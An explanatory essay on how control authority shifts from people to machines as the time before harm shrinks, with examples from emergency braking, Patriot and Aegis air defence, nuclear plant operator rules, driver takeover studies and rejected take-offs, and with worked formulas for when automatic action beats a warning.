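# Giving machines more authority as the time to impact shrinks in safety-critical control

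## Authority that depends on the time left

A safety-critical control system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a car's brakes, a railway's signalling or a battery of air-defence missiles. In most of these systems a person and a machine divide the work, and in some the division changes with the time left before harm. The machine provides information while the danger is distant, warns as the danger gets closer, and acts without waiting for approval in the last seconds. Most systems in service that work this way follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, though learned models now supply some of the information those rules use.

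Mercedes-Benz's PRE-SAFE Brake, an emergency braking system from around 2010, takes more control as a collision gets closer. Its radar scans about 200 metres of road at speeds between 30 and 200 km/h, according to *Reward 2010* (2010), a notice from the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP. Many cars with such a radar also show the driver the distance to the vehicle ahead, which requires no response. According to the car site Auto123, the system warns the driver with lights and sounds 2.6 seconds before the expected impact and, if the driver does not react, brakes partially at 1.6 seconds and fully at 0.6 seconds. If the driver brakes after the warning, the car applies the force needed to stop safely, however lightly they press the pedal.

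Full braking 0.6 seconds before impact comes too late to avoid the crash and only makes it less severe. A Mercedes-Benz manager told Auto123 that the company waited that long because research had found that full braking any earlier made drivers jerk the steering wheel or do something else that made matters worse.

Those three figures are values of the *time to impact*, the estimated time until harm occurs if nobody changes course. The points at which the car brakes on its own are *intervention thresholds*. *Authority*, meaning permission to act without someone else's approval, shifts at these thresholds. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, distinguish authority from responsibility for the outcome, and they warn of a double bind when whoever is responsible lacks the authority to affect the outcome. A driver is in roughly that position if the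 car brakes hard on an empty motorway and is then hit from behind.

A *safe state* is a condition the system can enter at little risk. A stopped train is usually in one, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state that is as easy to reach. *Hand-back* is the return of authority to a person after the machine has intervened. In cars, it can happen mid-manoeuvre. Regulation 152 of UNECE, the United Nations commission that issues international vehicle rules, lets the driver override emergency braking at any time by a conscious action such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor.

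### Time available and time needed

A person can keep authority over a decision only if the time available is longer than the *time needed* to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The time available ends at the *last safe moment*, the latest time at which an action can still prevent the harm. That moment comes before the impact because the action takes time to work.

For a car closing on a stationary obstacle the sum is easy. Let *d* be the distance, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration under full braking. The time to impact is *d/v*. Stopping takes *v²/2a* metres, so braking must begin at least *v/2a* seconds before the projected impact, and the driver has

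time available = *d/v* − *v/2a*.

In an invented example, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so the last safe moment to brake is 1.25 seconds before impact. Its driver needs 0.8 seconds to notice an obstacle, 1.0 to understand the situation, 0.5 to decide and 0.4 to get a foot on the brake, which adds up to 2.7 seconds. If the obstacle comes into view at 100 metres, the time to impact is 5 seconds and the time available is 3.75 seconds, so the driver can keep the decision with about a second to spare.

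If the obstacle comes into view at 70 metres, the time to impact is 3.5 seconds and the time available is 2.25 seconds. The same driver, responding just as well, starts to brake 16 metres from the obstacle and hits it at 43 km/h. A machine that needs 0.2 seconds to respond could wait until 1.45 seconds before impact and still stop the car in time.

The 2.7-second figure does not reflect how widely measured response times vary. If drivers have only the typical response time available, about half will respond too late. The time to impact is also an estimate, and it becomes wrong as soon as the car ahead speeds up or turns off.

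Regulators already work with warning times that leave drivers little real choice. *UN R152* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises a 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 152 that would require a collision warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or at the start of braking if the danger appears too late for that. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) reports that students in a driving simulator took about 1.3 seconds on average to start braking after a correct alert. A 0.8-second warning may therefore prepare drivers for the car's braking, but it does not give most of them time to brake first.

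### The level at which silence means yes

The usual vocabulary for dividing decisions between people and computers comes from work on remotely operated submarines and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of ten levels of automation, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it offers fewer, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At levels 8 and 9 it informs the person only under certain conditions, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

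Level 6 lies between the level where the computer needs a person's approval to act and the level where it acts and then reports what it did. The computer gives the person a limited time to forbid the action, and carries it out if they don't. This is called a *time-limited veto*. If the person doesn't answer because they are busy, confused or never heard the alarm, the action goes ahead, whereas at level 5 it would not happen without their approval.

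The value of the veto therefore also depends on whether the veto window is as long as the operator needs. During the Iraq war, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution. That is longer than the two seconds available in a car, but the displays were confusing and often wrong and the operators lacked training, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, and Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

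Level 6 also delays the machine's action. Inagaki and his co-authors compared designs for a car that follows another in traffic when the car in front brakes hard. One design, at level 6, warned the driver, waited two seconds, and braked if the driver had done nothing. At 72 km/h, a car covers 40 metres in that time. Another design braked and warned at the same moment. It fit none of the ten existing levels, so the group added level 6.5, where the machine acts as soon as it tells the person what it is going to do. The car stops as early as it would at level 7, and the driver is less likely to wonder what is going on. However, the driver can no longer veto the braking before it starts and can only override it once it has begun.

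No level is best on every measure. Inagaki describes a computer simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the task, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents mostly use coarser terms. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined these terms for robotic weapons. A weapon with a person *in the loop* selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a person *on the loop* selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a person *out of the loop* needs no human input to do either. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, level 5 is clearly in the loop and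 level 10 is clearly out of it. Level 6 is on the loop, and so is level 7 as long as the person can still stop what the machine has started.

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are no longer useful. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that which term applies to a person depends on which process is being considered. The example is cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver, who steers and switches the system on and off, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is managing speed and distance. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for how good the human involvement has to be.

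Having enough time to act is part of the missing standard. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* points out that many autonomous systems act too fast for people to challenge them. An operator who has an override button but only half a second to use it meets the definition of "on the loop" but is in practice out of it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which adapts the scale to AI models that write, defend and test software, requires that an overseer have enough time for the decision and does not count an operator without it as oversight.

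### Who moves the authority, and when

*Adaptive automation* reallocates tasks between person and machine during operation, according to set criteria. Inagaki sorts the criteria into critical events, measurements of the operator's workload or performance, and models that predict either. A time to impact that falls below a threshold is a critical event. Engineers favour critical events because they are the simplest trigger to build, since the machine has to detect something in the world but does not have to infer the operator's mental state.

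Many researchers call a system "adaptive" only if the machine switches authority, as when a car brakes by itself, and "adaptable" if the person does, as when a pilot engages the autopilot. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treats both as *traded* control, in which person and machine take turns at a task, as opposed to *shared* control, in which both work on it at the same time.

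Relying on people to hand over authority themselves has a weakness in emergencies. William Rouse, an early researcher in the field, argued in 1988 that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it. Some experiments reviewed by Inagaki partly support this. In one, switching by the computer seemed more beneficial than switching by the person when workload could jump abruptly. In another, tired participants were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to. Other experiments in the same review favoured leaving the switch to the person.

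Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, found a similar split across 14 empirical studies, most of them on cars and aircraft. Overall performance tended to be better when the machine did the switching, while people's trust and awareness of the situation were better when they did it themselves. The pattern is loose, and they caution against applying it to any particular setting. For a danger two seconds away, performance probably matters more. The loss of awareness shows up later, when the machine hands back control.

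The phrase "taking authority" is slightly misleading, because someone gave the machine permission beforehand. In Inagaki's account of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, the operator controls everything in one mode. In another, the process is automatic but the operator must press the fire button. In a third, the ship's defences act without intervention, because the operator may not manage the required actions in time. A small set of fixed rules determines how the system operates. A crew that permits the third mode before an attack has decided, with time to think, how to handle a class of situations, but it has not judged the particular aircraft that later appears on the screen.

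A person who hands over control during an event can judge the case at hand, but needs time to do so. Permission set in advance takes no time during the event, but its quality depends on how well someone predicted what the event would look like. The people making that prediction may be far away. For emergency braking, they are the manufacturer and the regulator, and the driver may never have thought about it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would limit advance permission to reversible actions with bounded consequences, and would keep a person able to halt the machine in real time.

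### Time and the other grounds for delegation

Even if a person has too little time to decide during the event, it does not follow that the machine should decide, because doing nothing may be better. Whether it is better depends on the stakes, whether anyone can undo the action, and how often the machine is wrong. A car can release its brakes a moment after a *false activation* (an intervention when there was no danger), but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft.

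High stakes can also favour human control when there is too little time for it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) matches the amount of human oversight to the level of risk, and concludes that safety-critical manoeuvres in autonomous vehicles, such as collision avoidance, require human confirmation or direct human authority. That follows from risk alone, but in the 70-metre case above it would mean a crash at 43 km/h, because a driver who cannot brake in time will not confirm in time either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calibrates human oversight of AI agents to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, but also omits time. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, takes some account of time, accepting more autonomy only where people can monitor and interrupt the system and take over in time.

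Workload is a separate reason to give machines more authority, though it matters partly because it affects how long an operator needs to respond. An operator may need ten seconds to handle one alarm but a minute to handle six, even if the plant is heating up no faster. The remedy may then be to relieve the operator of five alarms and leave the sixth decision with them.

The time available also depends on choices about speed and equipment. At 54 km/h instead of 72, the driver who sees the obstacle at 70 metres has 3.7 seconds and needs 2.7, so the driver keeps the decision. Better sensors or an earlier warning would also give the driver enough time. It is therefore fair to ask why time is short before a designer gives the machine authority for that reason.

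### Fixed rules and learned models

Inagaki also describes a refinement of the scale by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. In cars on sale in 2026, learned models do much of the first two steps. Neural networks pick out pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in camera images and classify them. The later steps of emergency braking are usually done by conventional software, which computes a time to impact from distance and closing speed, compares it with a threshold and commands the brakes.

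Driverless cars make more use of learned models, which predict what other road users will do and help plan the path. Some developers train a single network to produce a driving path from camera images. In AI agents that run on language models, the learned model itself selects the action, and any fixed rules limit what it may do without approval.

A fixed threshold does not make the whole system predictable when its input comes from a learned model. If the rule is to brake 1.45 seconds before impact but the network recognises a pedestrian only at 0.8 seconds, the car brakes too late even though the rule works as written.

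## How long people need to respond

The driver in the braking example needed 2.7 seconds to respond. A driver who was already looking at the right part of the road might need 1.5 seconds, and one who was talking to a passenger might need five. Response time is therefore a distribution, and a designer who picks a single figure from it also determines how many people will respond too late.

The distribution is lopsided. Nobody responds in less than a few tenths of a second, but a confused person can take almost any amount of time, so most responses cluster at the short end and a few stretch far to the right. Engineers often model this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It has two parameters: the median *m*, which half of all responses beat, and the log standard deviation *σ*, which sets the spread. If *t* seconds are available, then

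chance of being late = 1 − Φ( ln(*t/m*) / *σ* ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A plot of this chance against *t* is a *time-reliability curve*.

A hypothetical operator with a median response time of 10 seconds and a *σ* of 0.6 is late in 50% of cases when 10 seconds are available, 12% when 20 are available, and 3% when 30 are available. Each additional ten seconds prevents fewer failures than the last, and reducing them to 1 in 1,000 takes 64 seconds. Designing for the mean response time works poorly, because the mean here is 12 seconds and an operator who has 12 seconds is late 38% of the time.

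The time available varies too. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on nuclear plants, describes how analysts usually get the time required from walkthroughs, training records and interviews, then reduce it to one number, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. That can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. In the example, if the time available has a median of 20 seconds but a log standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of being late rises from 12% to 17%, assuming the time available and the time required are independent. They may well be related, since an accident that develops unusually fast may also be unusually hard to understand.

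The best-known time-reliability curve comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often nuclear plant crews will fail at a task. On its standard curve, the chance that a crew still lacks a correct diagnosis is 1 in 10 at 10 minutes after an abnormal event, 1 in 100 at 20 minutes and 1 in 1,000 at 30. A lognormal curve with a median of about four and a half minutes and a *σ* of 0.6 passes close to all three points, but at 60 minutes it gives less than 1 in 100,000, whereas THERP gives 1 in 10,000. THERP's figure seems more plausible, because extra time does little to help a crew that has settled on the wrong diagnosis.

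Neither figure is based on measurements, though. The THERP curve came from expert judgment, and Jung, Kim and Park (2024) point out in *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* that the curve is still widely used more than four decades later, although control rooms have changed a great deal.

### Rules in nuclear and process plants

Nuclear engineers turn such curves into a rule for when a safety analysis may *credit* an operator action, meaning count on it to keep an accident within limits. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), the first edition of the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, set time tests for these actions. The designer may leave an action to the operator if it passes, but must otherwise automate it or redesign the system. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual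 Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how a plant calculates, validates and tracks the time limits for manual actions.

Regulators and designers in countries such as Germany and Sweden use a blunter convention, the "30-minute rule". The safety analysis assumes that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems must keep the plant safe during that time. Operators may still act earlier, but the design can't depend on it. Giving automatic systems authority over this period allows the crew half an hour to work out what is happening.

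Chemical plants and refineries have many more alarms and usually less severe accidents, so their standards concentrate on which alarm an operator should deal with first. The main American standard is ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, whose 2016 edition is still current. Under ISA-18.2, before an alarm goes into service, engineers write down its cause, the consequence of ignoring it and what the operator should do, and then assign it a priority. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, works in much the same way. In both, priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how long the operator has to prevent it. The international counterpart, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, last revised in 2022, also covers allowable response times.

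Suppose a solvent tank will overflow in five minutes and a reactor will overheat in forty. The overheating would be the worse accident, but an operator who can close the tank's inlet valve in a minute should do that first. If the tank were going to overflow in 20 seconds, an alarm would be of little use, and the plant would need an automatic cut-off.

These priorities depend on the operator being able to attend to the alarm. EEMUA 191 treats an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as manageable, but a plant in trouble can produce hundreds. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a paper by Siemens, which sells control systems, lists wrong priorities as one reason operators don't know which alarm to answer first during an upset.

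### Drivers taking over from automation

Researchers have measured response times far more often in cars than in power plants. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The *time budget* is the time between that request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation, and the *takeover time* is how long the driver takes to brake, steer or otherwise resume control.

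*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Nearly all came from simulators, and only five experiments used a real car.

The table gives the average differences between pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

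| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by display only | −1.41 s |

Each of the figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration comes from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

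The first row makes it harder to tell from these data how much time people need, because people take longer when they have more time. The slowest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and those drivers could presumably have taken over faster if they had needed to. Takeover times in relaxed conditions therefore overstate what people need in an emergency. But a driver who hurries may understand less of the situation, so a fast takeover doesn't prove that the driver had enough time.

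A second problem, which has the opposite effect, is that the 520 values are averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer, and the collisions are among the outliers. The spread also grows with the mean (the correlation is 0.82), so whatever slows the average driver by a second probably slows the slowest drivers by more.

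*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles to find out how long the time budget should be. Researchers have often used a budget of seven seconds. In one reviewed experiment, younger drivers who were reading took 3.6 seconds on average to make a first input and older ones took 4.3, both with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If those times are lognormal, 5% of the younger group and 8% of the older one would need more than seven seconds. The situation was not urgent, so some of them could have been quicker, but the first input only starts the manoeuvre.

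Researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average left about six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Liang and colleagues would have the car predict each driver's takeover time, from cues such as gaze and hand position, and add a buffer. They don't favour simply making the budget very long, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. But if the predicted time is too short for a particular driver, the car will ask too late, and the driver has no way of knowing.

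Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed 6,206 in detail. The cars had partial automation, which the driver must supervise at all times. The driver began to act before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, the shortest time to impact was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to impact reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

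A designer who measures response time only up to the driver's first input will therefore underestimate the time needed. Wang and Zhou conclude that the car should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking builds up. Designers of aircraft collision warnings and train braking systems also assume a response time, and they too must decide at what point the response ends.

### Approving a machine's advice in seconds

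A driver who brakes for an obstacle can see it. Someone who approves a machine's recommendation has to form their own view of the case and compare it with the recommendation, which takes longer, even though pressing the button takes almost no time. One reasonable test of whether they made a real decision is whether they would have refused a wrong recommendation.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, while seeing a learned model's estimate. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Reliance on the model rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its estimate). More experienced participants relied on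 the model less.

The model made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold when working alone ended up on the wrong side along with the model. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points against 19, though with so few cases the difference could be chance.

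Time pressure had a clearer effect on people judging whether two photographs showed the same face. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and then gave a final answer. The system improved accuracy most when participants had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. When it was wrong, it made them less accurate at every duration. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants couldn't look again, just as an operator can't once the display has changed.

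On average, people with the system's help were still less accurate than the system alone. This can happen when a person overrules more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a machine is right in 92 cases out of 100, and a hurried person overrules 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The person corrects about three errors and introduces nearly five. The person's check may still be worth having if a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal, as it does when the recommendation is to fire a weapon.

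Giving people more information about the machine's reasoning doesn't seem to make up for having less time to respond. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They were less accurate with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Explanations helped in general, but they didn't reduce the harm from time pressure, probably because reading them takes time.

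More time is only a partial remedy. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of an AI's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice. It also matters whether people see the advice before or after forming their own judgment. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide for themselves first. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first. When people have only seconds to respond, a designer may have to give up their independent judgment to get an answer in time.

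Time pressure may also make people feel less responsible for their decisions. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 military cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide on simulated drone strikes, with and without AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, their sense of responsibility averaged 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4, and it fell from 75.2 to 69.1 when they had AI advice. The differences and the sample were small, and the researchers reported no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked.

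If the person responds too late, the action is blocked when the machine needs approval but goes ahead under a time-limited veto. Suppose the operator with a median response time of 10 seconds has 20 seconds to respond, and when they respond in time they refuse 40% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones. If the machine needs approval, 53% of wrong actions and 83% of right ones go ahead. Under a time-limited veto, 65% of wrong actions and 96% of right ones do. The operator's speed and care are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on whether taking a wrong action or missing a right one does more harm.

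## When a machine should act instead of warn

A warning prevents harm only if someone responds to it in time. Automatic action doesn't need a response, so it prevents more accidents with the same sensors. But when the sensors are wrong, a warning only annoys people, while automatic action brakes a car or fires a missile. The choice depends on how likely the person is to respond in time and how much harm a false activation would do.

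### Inagaki and Sheridan's model

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warnings with automatic braking for a car whose driver has not reacted when the vehicle in front brakes hard. The car's computer classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, checks whether the driver is braking. If the driver is not, the computer gives a warning in one design and applies the brakes in the other. The mathematics is the same whether the computer classifies the traffic with fixed rules or a learned model.

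Letters without quotation marks stand for what is really the case, and letters in quotation marks for the computer's classification of it. The model needs three probabilities:

- P("U"|U) is the chance that the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe when it is unsafe.
- P("NA"|NA) is the chance that it registers "no action" when the driver is taking no action.
- P(IA|warning) is the chance that the driver initiates an action after a warning.

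If the traffic is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the chance of preventing the accident is

with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

If the three values are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, a warning prevents the accident with probability 0.65 and automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.93. Of 1,000 drivers who fail to react to a real danger, 279 crash because they do not act on a correct warning, although automatic braking would have saved them.

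Automatic braking is bound to prevent more accidents than a warning in this calculation, because it doesn't depend on the driver responding and because Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the brakes work and prevent the crash. The size of the difference is more informative, and it depends on how early the warning comes. If the warning comes so late that only three in ten drivers respond, it prevents 28% of the accidents, while automatic braking still prevents 93%.

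Multiplying the first two factors is correct only if the two checks fail independently, as Inagaki and Sheridan assume. The assumption hardly matters in this emergency, because both checks succeed in 93% of cases if their failures never coincide and in 95% if they coincide as often as possible. Automatic braking therefore prevents between 93% and 95% of the accidents, and a warning prevents between 65% and 67%.

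When the traffic is safe (S) and the driver is rightly doing nothing, the computer intervenes by mistake with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA) in both designs. A false warning annoys drivers and makes them trust the system less, while false braking can get the car hit from behind. A third kind of error, in which the computer fails to detect that the driver is already braking, is rare because the car can easily sense its own brakes. It also does little harm because the driver only feels the car brake harder than expected.

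### Adding the cost of mistakes

Inagaki and Sheridan describe these consequences but don't quantify them. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) had already done so in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, with a criterion that compares a person's misses and false alarms with a machine's, based on how serious each mistake is and how common failures are. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this criterion covers accuracy but not speed.

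The following extension is this text's own and puts cost and speed together in the simplest way. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, given what the machine has detected, and let *r* be the chance that a warned person acts in time. If the danger is real and nobody acts, the loss is *L*. A false activation costs *C*. A false warning costs nothing, and automatic action always prevents the harm. The expected losses are

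if the machine warns: *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

if the machine acts: (1 − *p*)*C*.

Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the evidence must exceed before the machine should act. The table gives this threshold for two cases, one where a false activation does a hundredth of the harm that a correct activation prevents, and one where it does as much harm as a correct activation prevents.

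| Chance that the person acts in time (*r*) | Bar if *L* = 1,000 and *C* = 10 | Bar if *C* = *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 53% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% |

### Why braking is easier to justify than firing

Having less time changes this calculation only by changing *r*. When the person can no longer respond at all, the bar reaches its lowest value, *C*/(*C* + *L*), and losing more time doesn't lower it further.

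Emergency braking is roughly the first case. Needless braking usually causes a fright and occasionally a rear-end collision, while failing to detect a pedestrian may kill someone. When the driver has almost no time left, braking is justified even if the danger is probably not real. Firing at an aircraft that might be an airliner is closer to the second case. Even if the crew has no time at all, the machine should not fire unless the aircraft is more likely than not to be hostile. To justify automatic firing, a designer therefore has to improve identification.

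The consequences of a false activation depend on the target as well as the weapon. If a fast object falling towards a base can only be a rocket, a needless shot may waste little more than an interceptor, so letting the machine fire is easier to justify. It is harder to justify if the same radar track could be a friendly aircraft. The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft were in this second situation, regardless of what their displays showed.

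Two of the simplifications need checking. First, a hurried operator may approve firing on a harmless aircraft, which makes asking them less useful. If the probability of this is *q*, then *C* in the formula becomes (1 − *q*)*C*. With *C* = *L*, the bar stays at 50% or above, provided the operator is at least as likely to act on a real threat as on a false one. Second, the machine's action may fail. If it prevents the harm with probability *e*, then 1 − *r* becomes *e* − *r*, which raises the bar. When *C* = *L*, firing an interceptor that works four times in five isn't justified below 56%, even if the crew has no time to respond. If the machine is no more likely to succeed than the person, time pressure doesn't justify letting it act.

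Designers easily overestimate *p*, because most alarms from a very accurate sensor can still be false if real dangers are rare. Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock calculated this for collision warnings in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Their example system detects 99.2% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of harmless events. If one event in 1,000 is an impending collision, only one alarm in six is true. If the rate is one in 10,000, only one alarm in 50 is true.

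With the braking costs above, a one-in-six chance justifies automatic braking in every row of the table. A one-in-50 chance justifies it only if the driver has less than about an even chance of reacting. Neither probability is nearly high enough to justify an action for which *C* = *L*.

Parasuraman and Hancock also considered a far better system that missed only one in 10,000 real dangers and gave false alarms for only one in 10,000 harmless events. They took the frequency of danger from a simulation, based on highway traffic in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that produced 173 crashes per million stops by the vehicle ahead. At these rates, about 63% of alarms would be true. A weapon with the same error rates, facing equally rare threats, could fire on its own if the crew had one chance in ten of responding, which sets the threshold at 53%, but not if they had an even chance, which raises it to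 67%.

### Waiting for a better judgment

A machine that waits can collect more evidence. The car ahead may turn off, or a flickering radar echo may disappear, so a judgment made later is usually more accurate. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest waiting as a simple way to reduce false interventions, but they note that a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

The driver in the first example needs 2.7 seconds to respond, so a warning must come 3.95 seconds before impact for the car to brake in time. Automatic braking can wait until 1.45 seconds before impact, which allows 2.5 more seconds to collect evidence. Suppose that 3% of the situations that look dangerous at 3.95 seconds really are, compared with 60% of those that still look dangerous at 1.45 seconds. Then 97 out of 100 early warnings would be false, compared with 40 out of 100 late ones, but a late warning would leave this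 driver too little time to respond.

False warnings also make later warnings less effective. Parasuraman and Hancock note that people tend to ignore or switch off alarms that are usually false. This reduces *r*, which lowers the threshold for automatic action. A manufacturer could therefore have a strong case for automatic braking partly because its own warnings are poor, so it should first check whether better warnings would restore the driver's response. The same caution applies to anything else that lowers *r*, including deliberate delay, which shortens the time left to respond.

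In most cars, the practical answer is to warn early and brake late. In the model, a warning followed by automatic braking prevents the same 93% of accidents as automatic braking alone if both rely on the same two checks. With the warning, however, drivers prevent 65% of accidents themselves, and the car has to brake only for the other 28%. The computer doesn't intervene when it detects that the driver is braking, so an early warning reduces how often it has to take authority.

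### Engine failure during take-off

Waiting is not always possible, and the right action can change while someone is deciding. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still have enough runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can take off safely on its remaining engines.

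The rule is simple, but Inagaki notes that pilots have only a second or two to recognise the alarm, analyse the situation, decide and begin stopping the aircraft. According to figures from the 1990s in Inagaki's paper in Scerbo and Mouloua, crews rejected about one take-off in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of those ended in an overrun. In 58% of these overruns, the crew had begun stopping above V1. Continuing the take-off or braking correctly could have prevented 80% of the overruns.

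Inagaki compared the expected loss when a pilot decides with the expected loss when an automated system does. The engine alarm can be false. The pilot takes time to respond and may misjudge the alarm or be unable to tell whether it is genuine. The result depends on the speed at which the alarm appears:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide. At this speed there is presumably time to recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless stop.
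- Closer to V1, while at least the automated system could still begin to stop in time, either may be better, depending on the circumstances.
- Almost at V1, when neither could begin to stop in time, the automated system should decide, and it should continue the take-off.

In the last case, the engine has failed before V1, so a pilot may follow the rule for stopping without realising that the aircraft will pass V1 before the brakes come on. The machine has authority only to continue the take-off. Inagaki did not propose letting it stop the aircraft at that point, because no pilot would accept automation that rejects a take-off the pilot is trying to continue.

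Inagaki concluded that this decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Inagaki also found that a pilot who can't tell whether the alarm is genuine has a lower expected loss if they treat it as false, because an unnecessary stop at high speed is dangerous and *C* is therefore large.

A better display could reduce the need to transfer authority. "Engine failure" means "stop" at one speed and "continue" at another, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. In Inagaki's model, the pilot in the last case would do as well as the automated system if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments with two colleagues, Inagaki found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with authority switching between pilot and machine.

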